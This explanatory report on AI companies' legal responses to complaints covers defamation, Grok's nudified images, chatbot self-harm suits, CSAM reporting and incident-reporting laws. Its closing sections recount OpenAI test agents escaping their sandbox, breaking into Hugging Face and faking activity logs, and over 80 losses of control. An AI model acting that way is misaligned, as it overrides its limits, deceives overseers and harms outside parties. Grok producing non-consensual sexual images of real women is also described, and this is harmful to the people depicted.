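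Blocking a name is the AI equivalent of over-removal. It stops every true statement about a person along with the false one, and it affects other people with the same name. It still appeals to companies that fear a lawsuit, because correcting what a model says about one person in every possible conversation is much harder.

OpenAI won the best-known American case, *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and ChatGPT falsely stated that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The journalist soon realised this was wrong and did not publish it. In May 2025 a Georgia judge held, without a trial, that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors, would not have taken the answer as fact. She also found that Walters had failed to show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any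 loss.

The ruling rested on ordinary libel law, not Section 230, so a developer can win such a case even without immunity. But Walters had never asked OpenAI for a correction. If he had, and ChatGPT had kept repeating the accusation to people who believed it, OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that it was not at fault. A specific complaint could therefore matter much more in a future case.

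### Grok and pictures of real women

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

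On January 2, a woman in South Carolina posted a picture of herself fully clothed. The next day she found that Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced an image of her in a revealing bikini (Hendrix, 2026). According to her complaint, the image stayed up for three days, and she missed work while trying to get it removed (Bloomberg Law, *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*). Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, says that xAI failed to remove sexual images of her after she asked it to.

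On January 3 Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. On January 9 X limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on January 12, and on January 14 X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. St. Clair sued on January 15, and the woman from South Carolina brought a class action on January 23.

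Both women therefore sued after the main change to the product. X may have expected lawsuits, but it faced regulators and worldwide publicity first. The individual requests the two women describe seem to have achieved much less than that pressure did. The 48-hour rule was not yet in force, and it would not have covered the bikini picture anyway.

The lawsuits could also show where immunity ends. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes a ruling that Section 230 protected X against a claim over images users had posted, but Grok's images come from the company's own model. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March over sexual images that Grok had allegedly made from their photographs. In *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors*, Miller (2026) expects that case to test the limits of Section 230.

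xAI has tried to move some of the cost to other people. It sued a Grok user who already faced criminal charges, and wants him to cover its losses if his alleged victims sue the company, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. It has also sued St. Clair in Texas. Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* explains its argument that she broke its terms of service by suing in New York. The threat of such a suit might discourage other victims from suing, which would lower the company's legal risk without making the model any safer.

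### Minnesota's ban

Liability under a 2025 Texas law still depends on knowledge or a report. The owner of a website or app is liable to the person in a nudified picture if the owner knew she had not consented, or failed to remove it promptly after being told about it (Fortune, 2026).

Minnesota has gone further with a law, enacted on May 7, 2026, that forbids websites and apps from letting users create realistic fakes that show the intimate parts of an identifiable person. The Next Web (2026) reports that each violation can cost up to $500,000. The legislature acted after a man used social media photographs to make sexual images of more than 80 women he knew. A company breaks this law when it lets a user make such an image, even if it answers every complaint within an hour.

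On July 27, five days before the law took effect, xAI sued to block it as "an overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". On July 31 and again on September 4, a federal judge refused to halt the law. He doubted that xAI faced urgent harm, since it had waited almost three months to sue. On October 2 an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). That order does not settle whether the law is constitutional. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) expresses little sympathy for Musk but also argues that the legislature drafted the ban too broadly.

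### Self-harm

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway rejected the company's request to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech (Brittain, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *Google, chatbot maker to face bulk of suit over teen suicide* (2025) reports that she let most of the claims proceed, including wrongful death. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

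Character.AI announced new safety measures on the day Garcia sued. A year later, it said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025. OpenAI promised parental controls a week later and introduced them on September 29.

The timing suggests that the lawsuits had an effect, but a company that announces new measures on the day a lawsuit is filed must have started work on them earlier. Government pressure was also growing. By the time Character.AI announced its ban for minors, the FTC had demanded information from chatbot companies, and California had passed a law on companion chatbots.

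In both cases, the parents discovered most of what the chatbots had written only after the deaths, so the lawsuits were the first detailed complaints. Neither case depended on a report that the company had ignored. The families claim that the company should have foreseen the danger and designed a safer product. Earlier complaints from other users could help to prove that claim, which gives developers a reason to take such complaints seriously.

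Companies can also try to change the rules. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found that technology companies were trying to get state chatbot laws worded to exempt some of their main products.

### Publicity, money and easy fixes

The table compares the cases. The times start from different events, so they don't rank the companies by speed.

| Complaint | Legal basis | Response | Timing |
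|---|---|---|---|
| Lyrics in Claude | Copyright | Anthropic agreed to keep its filters and answer notices | 14 months after the lawsuit, but filters already existed |
| Characters in Sora | Copyright | OpenAI promised owners more control | 3 days after launch |
| King's likeness in Sora | Varies by state | OpenAI blocked it | 16 days after launch |
| False claims in ChatGPT | Libel | OpenAI blocked some names | Unknown |
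| Undressed women in Grok | Unsettled | X restricted edits of real people | 11 days after Musk's warning |
| Self-harm, Character.AI | Negligence and product defects | Ban on open-ended chats for minors | 12 months after the lawsuit |
| Self-harm, ChatGPT | Negligence and product defects | Parental controls | 34 days after the lawsuit |

The strength of the legal claim does not predict these responses well. X changed Grok within days although nobody knew whether Section 230 applied, while the publishers needed more than a year of litigation to get a formal complaints procedure. Publicity is an obvious alternative explanation, since Sora and Grok both made headlines around the world and, in the model, bad press raises R, the gain in reputation from acting.

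The complainants' resources may matter too. Disney, Universal's music business and the King estate all have lawyers, and a studio can offer an AI company a valuable licence. The woman from South Carolina who tried to get her picture removed had neither advantage. Her case is the closest in the table to an ordinary harm report, and it got the weakest individual response.

Some fixes are also far more disruptive than others. OpenAI can block Darth Vader or Brian Hood without affecting most users. A chatbot that refuses to discuss sadness would fail many people who need to talk. Character.AI had to give up part of its business to exclude minors from its main feature. The earlier model leaves out this disruption, which is small when a provider deletes one post but not when it changes a product that millions of people use.

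All seven cases reached a court or the news, so they can't show how AI companies treat most complaints. A developer may quietly fix many problems users report through a feedback button and ignore many more. Lawyers also choose cases they think they can win, so complaints with a strong legal basis appear in the record more often than weak ones, regardless of how companies respond to them.

Researchers could learn more by sending developers matched complaints about reproducible outputs, such as a copied song lyric, a false accusation against a consenting volunteer and an insulting portrayal of a dead person. They could then repeat the prompts every day and record when each output stops. They would need to try many rewordings of each prompt, because a filter might block only the reported wording.

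## Reports about users that AI companies pass to the authorities

An AI company can respond to a complaint about its model by changing the model, and if the danger comes from a user, it can also tell the authorities. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material, but no similar federal statute covers threats of violence. OpenAI filed 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. In June 2025 it banned a user who had described gun violence, but it did not tell the police. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

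### The duty to report child abuse material

Section 2258A of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires a provider to report apparent child abuse material "as soon as reasonably possible" after gaining "actual knowledge" of it. The report goes to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC is a private non-profit that reviews the reports and makes them available to police in the United States and abroad.

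A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $600,000, or $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users. For later failures, the maximum rises to $850,000, or $1 million for the larger providers. Until May 2024, the maximums were $150,000 for a first failure and $300,000 for later ones, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code.

The rules on what a report must contain are much looser. A provider has "sole discretion" over whether to include the user's email address, location and the images themselves, so it can apparently meet its duty with a report that gives the police nothing to investigate.

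Providers also don't have to monitor their users or search for abuse material. Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher who criticised the Take It Down Act, gives the constitutional reason in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025). The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, but not by private companies. If a company scans its users' files because the government requires it, a court may treat the company as a government agent. The scan would then be a warrantless search, and prosecutors might be unable to use what it found. A law that forced companies to search could therefore help offenders escape conviction.

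Pfefferkorn expects accused offenders to go free because the FTC's September 2025 settlement with Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, made monitoring compulsory. Prosecutors could answer that Aylo agreed to the terms.

Because the duty to report depends on what a company knows, a company that does not search has little to report. Grimm's *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) cites Apple as an example, which filed 267 reports in 2023. Meta filed more than 84% of all reports every year from 2019 to 2023. A high count may reflect thorough searching rather than an unusual amount of abuse on a company's services.

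In May 2024, the REPORT Act extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. This allows a rare comparison of voluntary and compulsory reports to the same tipline. Platforms sent 8,480 reports about child sex trafficking in 2023, when reporting it was voluntary, according to NCMEC's *The work never stops*. In 2025, NCMEC received 105,877.

Trafficking is unlikely to have grown twelvefold in two years, so the increase is good evidence that the law made companies report more. But the higher fines came in at the same time, and NCMEC also issued guidelines to help companies recognise trafficking. The count doesn't show how many of the extra reports helped the police find a child.

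### Amazon's million reports

NCMEC received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page breaks down the 2025 total into rounded numbers that add up to slightly less than it.

| What the 2025 report was about | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's matches in AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Users putting an abuse file into an AI tool or altering one, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
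| AI involved in some unknown way | 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse images from a file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Other companies' finds in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | 7,000 |
| Other uses of AI, such as abusive chats | 3,000 |

Only about 1 report in 200 clearly concerned a user who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse images. Amazon's reports came from scans of the material it uses to train its models. Its software compared the files' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images, which show real victims.

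The public misunderstood AI-linked CyberTipline reports for months. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn traces the confusion to the "Generative AI" box on the reporting form, which companies tick for AI-made images, known abuse images in training data and users' prompts. When NCMEC announced 485,000 AI-linked reports for the first half of 2025, The New York Times described a flood of AI-made abuse images. Amazon had sent 380,000 of those reports, and in January 2026 it told Bloomberg that none of them concerned AI-generated material.

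Amazon also said it had deliberately set its scans to catch too much, which produced a high percentage of false positives. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports included neither the file nor its fingerprint. In The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026), Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, calls the company "an outlier". Amazon and all its subsidiaries filed just 64,195 reports in 2024.

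Amazon replied that its scans of training data could not provide as much detail as its consumer services, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. That is partly reasonable, because a picture copied from the public web isn't linked to an Amazon customer. But it doesn't explain why Amazon left out the fingerprint that had triggered the report.

The model of a provider's choice may explain why a company would report like this. A wrong report about training data annoys no user, so it costs Amazon only what it takes to send an automated message. Suppose each message costs one cent and ignoring a genuine match carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of an $850,000 fine. The expected fine for ignoring a genuine match is then $8.50, so reporting every match saves money on average if more than about 1 in 850 is genuine. Over-reporting resembles over-removal,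 but it burdens NCMEC and the police instead of the person whose post is removed.

The number of reports OpenAI sends has also grown, from about 75,000 in the first half of 2025 to 126,597 a year later. Some of that increase may come from more users or better detection. OpenAI says it may send several reports about the same user or picture, so the total is not a count of offenders.

### Reports the police can use

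In 2024, Stanford researchers, including Pfefferkorn, wrote that police received more CyberTipline reports than they could investigate and often couldn't tell which ones would lead them to a child in danger. Many platforms left basic details out of their reports. If a company did not record that an employee had looked at a file, the police might need a warrant to open it.

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* found that more than 10% of the industry's reports still lacked enough information to show where the offence took place. NCMEC names 12 companies for which this was true of more than half their reports, four of them AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI. Reports from Amazon and X.AI improved in early 2026, which suggests that at least some of the missing information had been available earlier.

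NCMEC classed 18.8 million reports as referrals, which usually give user details, images and a possible location. It classed another 4.5 million as informational because they contained too little information or an image that had already circulated widely. These figures add up to more than the 21.3 million reports NCMEC received in 2025, so they give only a rough idea of the share that police could use. A report classed as a referral may also not have been investigated. NCMEC marked about 53,000 reports, roughly 1 in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

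Companies are also poor at identifying AI-made images. Between 2023 and 2025 they labelled about 11,000 files as AI-generated, while NCMEC staff identified 158,000. This matters because police need to know whether a picture shows a real child they might still rescue.

Even the number of reports isn't always reliable. Grimm compared the yearly counts that seven companies published with the counts NCMEC published for them. Both counts covered the same messages, so Grimm allowed a difference of only 1%. For Meta and TikTok, which didn't publish suitable counts, Grimm checked whether later data files matched earlier ones. About half the organisations in the wider study published meaningful and reasonably accurate data, while the others published nothing useful or data with severe errors. The study did not include OpenAI. Even an accurate count would not show whether the reports were any good.

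### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five children aged 12 and 13 at her former school before killing herself.

OpenAI flagged and banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025, after she repeatedly described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. Employees discussed whether to call the police, but the company decided not to, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province's lawsuit alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke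 to the Journal, and no court has tested it.

OpenAI described its general policy later in 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* reports that software sent conversations about harming other people to human reviewers, who could tell the police if they found an imminent threat. That threshold is much higher than the one for a ban. Someone can write about shootings for weeks without naming a place or a date, and a reviewer may find the messages alarming but see no imminent threat. The policy also allowed reviewers to make a report without requiring them to.

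She must have regained access to ChatGPT after the ban, because OpenAI's court filing quotes her complaining about updates from autumn 2025, months later. OpenAI says she then announced she was moving to other AI tools, and that her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%. If a company bans a dangerous user without telling anyone, that user may continue on another service.

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it was strengthening its criteria for referring users to the police, according to arcanistzed's *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*. Altman also apologised. But British Columbia alleges that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

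Outsiders can't easily check who is right. OpenAI's transparency page gives an exact number of child exploitation reports but no number for threats of violence that it referred to the police. It also lists 28 emergency requests from authorities for user data in the first half of 2026. In the previous six months there were 10, and OpenAI disclosed data in one case, according to OpenAI's *Government requests for user data*. Those authorities already knew of an emergency, so the requests don't show how often OpenAI alerts authorities on its own initiative.

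### Lawsuits over a duty to warn

Victims and their families have filed dozens of suits against OpenAI in the United States, accusing it of negligence and of aiding the shooter. British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on September 21, 2026. The province wants OpenAI to help pay for a replacement school and mental health care, and it is seeking a court order to change how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. It claims in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police, could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). This is uncertain because it depends on what the police would have done eight months before the attack.

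OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the victims' suits. Its main argument, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), is that it has no "special duty to warn" like a psychotherapist's. American law does not usually make people responsible for stopping someone else's crime. California's highest court recognised an exception in the 1970s for therapists whose patients threaten an identifiable person. OpenAI argues that a chatbot company does not have that kind of relationship with its users.

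OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures support its claim that ChatGPT did not simply encourage her. They may also help the plaintiffs, because so many refusals mean that OpenAI had a lot of information suggesting that she might be dangerous. The plaintiffs point to other conversations, which OpenAI says they have quoted selectively.

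OpenAI has used a similar defence in a Florida case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. It is harder for OpenAI to claim that it could not have known about Tumbler Ridge, because employees had read the user's messages and banned her.

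If the court decides that reviewing an account can create a duty to warn, OpenAI will have a stronger reason to call the police about users it has already banned. Other companies may conclude that it is safer not to review accounts at all, which is how Wilkinson, in *Zeran*, expected providers to behave. If OpenAI wins, its decisions about violent users will still depend mainly on its own policy and fear of bad publicity.

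### Canada's bill

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 (2026) in the House of Commons on June 10, four months after the shooting. The bill would create a digital safety regulator and Canada's first specific duties for chatbot companies. The companies would need crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs an AI safety group in Canada, told the news agency that the bill's effect would depend on how the government works out the details.

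British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). The bill was still before Parliament in October, when the Department of Justice Canada (2026) published its review of the bill's effect on constitutional rights, including protection against unreasonable searches.

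### Privacy and false alarms

Critics expect a reporting duty to cause excessive reporting like Amazon's. An opinion article in the Epoch Times about the Canadian bill argues that penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue and unclear duties would push chatbot companies to monitor more conversations and report more people.

Threats are also much harder to judge than abuse images. Possessing a known abuse image is usually a crime in itself, and software can recognise the file. A message about a school shooting may come from a novelist, a frightened pupil or someone who is angry but would never hurt anyone. People may stop confiding violent thoughts in a chatbot if they expect the police to visit, and some of them might have taken its advice to get help.

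Because attackers are rare, even an accurate system would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack. Software detects 99 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which is about 100,000 people. Roughly 1 in 1,000 flagged users is then planning an attack. If human reviewers clear 99% of the innocent users and miss none of the attackers, the company would still report about ten innocent people for each attacker.

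Supporters of a duty to report can reply that ten police checks may be justified if they stop one mass shooting, provided that the police treat a report as a reason to ask questions and not as proof of guilt. Therapists already have to break confidentiality in some cases, but they know their patients, while a chatbot company may have only text from a stranger.

A narrower duty could also avoid much of the extra monitoring. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's software had already flagged the account and its employees had read the messages. A law could apply only when a human reviewer bans someone over a threat of violence, and could require the company to pass on the relevant messages and whatever it knows about the user's identity. Like section 2258A, it would not require companies to search, so it would raise fewer constitutional problems in the United States. But a company could reduce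 its reporting by reviewing fewer accounts or by letting software impose the bans.

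## Laws that require AI developers to report incidents

An AI company has less reason to file an incident report than to report a dangerous user, because an incident report concerns its own system and may embarrass it or help someone sue it. California has required incident reports since January 1, 2026, and New York will require them from January 1, 2027. The European Union has two reporting duties. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A California official later said that the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold.

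### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, gives four kinds of "critical safety incident" that they must report:

1. Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or injury.
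2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

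The Tumbler Ridge shooting happened six weeks after the law took effect, but it would not have qualified. Eight deaths are far below the threshold, and discussing violence with a user is not one of the three kinds of conduct.

A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The state's public records law does not cover these reports, but officials may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

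Failing to report carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A start-up below that threshold must also report if its model is equally large, but it does not face this penalty.

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

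### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a broader bill. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she wrote that it imposed wide duties "without adequate specificity" and that the legislature had agreed to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

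The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident but cuts the reporting deadline to 72 hours (law-firm summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Developers will report to the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Polk, another law firm, says a new office there will enforce some of the rules and the state attorney general will enforce others. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (eWEEK, *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*).

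The amendments removed some ways of checking whether a developer has reported everything. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the final Act does not require outside audits or protect whistleblowers. But the department can write detailed rules, which may settle some of the ambiguities in the definition that New York took from California.

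### The European Union's two duties

Article 73 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that employers use to screen job applicants. The provider must report a serious incident to the national authority in the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
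- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough, so this threshold is far lower than California's.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

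The two duties have different start dates. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers moved to postpone the high-risk rules it depends on until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Article 55 has applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking it until August 2, 2026.

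| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Developers of such models developed or operated in New York | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| Smallest harm that counts | One injury, if the developer lost control or someone tampered with the weights | Same as SB 53 | One death or serious injury, or a breach of fundamental rights law | Same as Article 73, and the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
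| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | National authority | AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Set by national law within EU limits | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
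| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026, before the delay to the high-risk rules | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $600 million. The same company would risk a $1 million penalty for hiding one incident from California.

### What the laws leave out

Each of these laws relies on the developer to notice an incident and decide that it qualifies. A company that reads the definition narrowly files nothing, and officials may never learn enough to dispute its reading. California's 15-day deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly may have less to report. The US duty to report child abuse material has the same weakness.

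Outsiders have little power to start the process. California lets members of the public report incidents through the confidential portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but SB 53 requires Cal OES to review only developers' reports and allows it to review the public's. Developers must publish a way for people to contact them but have no duty to answer. A user who reports a serious flaw can still have an indirect effect, because the developer can't easily claim later that it had not discovered the problem.

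The EU AI Act gives outsiders somewhat more influence. A business that uses a high-risk AI system and identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and anyone can complain to the national authority about a suspected breach of the Act.

The American laws also set a very high threshold of harm for reporting. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that if companies report only mass casualties or enormous damage, officials learn little that they would not learn from the news. The paper notes that Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition as the California and New York laws. It argues that developers should have to report a stolen model or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

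A high threshold can keep an agency from wasting time on a flood of reports that contain little information, like Amazon's million reports about AI training data. But a state office could probably manage incident reports even with a lower threshold, because only a handful of developers would file them. Arnold and Llerena also suggest that most reports could arrive in periodic batches, with a fast deadline only for emergencies.

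The size of the training run is also a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. If a developer trains an equally capable model with less computing power, the model may fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations and not be covered by the law. To account for such changes, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature would still have to adopt them.

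### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in tests these laws well because a developer's system harmed another company, and the victim noticed first.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity, as it later acknowledges |
| July | Hugging Face detects the break-in and stops it |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent attacked it |
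| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| August 10 | A state official tells legislators that the incident was below SB 53's threshold |
| Late August | The research groups METR and Redwood Research publish an investigation |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |

OpenAI says it learned about the attack from Hugging Face days after it happened, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped from the test environment.

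The investigation by METR and Redwood does not establish when OpenAI should have known. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. They also agreed not to examine whether the company had responded properly to what it knew.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. That could include a report to a state or European agency, but the statement is too general to confirm this.

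### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Under SB 53, the incident could qualify only as deception of the developer. The other three categories don't apply because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena divide the deception category into three conditions and conclude that each is uncertain.

First, the agents must have deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The METR investigation later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. This makes the condition much easier to meet than it seemed in July.

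Second, the deception must have occurred outside a test designed to elicit it. This exclusion covers only tests meant to provoke deception against the developer, so KQED reads it too broadly in reporting that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and as far as Arnold and Llerena know, the test was not meant to involve an attack on a real company.

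The third condition, which is the hardest to satisfy, is that the incident must demonstrate a materially increased risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena think a break-in with limited costs falls far short of that. But SB 53 specifically lists unsupervised cyberattacks as a source of catastrophic risk, and this break-in was one. The law also does not require the deception itself to have caused any damage.

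Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". His office can choose a cautious reading of the law, and a court might agree with it. But Snow spoke about two weeks before the investigators published their findings on the falsified logs. If OpenAI discovered its role on July 21, its 15-day deadline to report was August 5, so it also had to decide whether to report before that investigation was public. A developer can amend a report after learning more, but the law has no similar procedure for reconsidering a decision not to report.

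New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force, so it did not require OpenAI to report. If the same thing happens in 2027, OpenAI will have 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, but the same three conditions will apply unless the Department of Financial Services clarifies them.

The strongest argument for a duty to report the attack rests on the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI signed the code of practice for these rules, which calls for serious cybersecurity breaches to be reported within five days, regardless of the number of victims. However, one of the models involved was unreleased, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission also could not impose fines until August 2, about two weeks after Hugging Face announced the attack. Article 73 of the Act covers only high-risk systems, so it would not have applied to a test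 of hacking skills.

So in July 2026, no law imposed both a clear duty to report the break-in and a fine for staying silent. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, five days after the victim, Hugging Face, announced the attack. Hugging Face had also told OpenAI about the attack by then, and together these would have made silence risky. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether developers disclose incidents that no outsider has noticed.

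Even a compulsory report to California might have added little to what OpenAI published. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a date and a short description would not answer, such as how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and how secure the test environment was.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and none of them triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local also mentions a case from May that OpenAI had not disclosed, in which Reuters linked the company's agents to the hijacking of a German website.

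### California's lawsuit

State officials used investigative powers that do not depend on SB 53's definition. California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Fifteen states also demanded more transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

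On November 16, Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

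The figure of 80 comes from one side of a lawsuit, and the incidents may range from trivial to serious. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any of them, because a loss of control counts under the law's third category only if someone dies or is injured.

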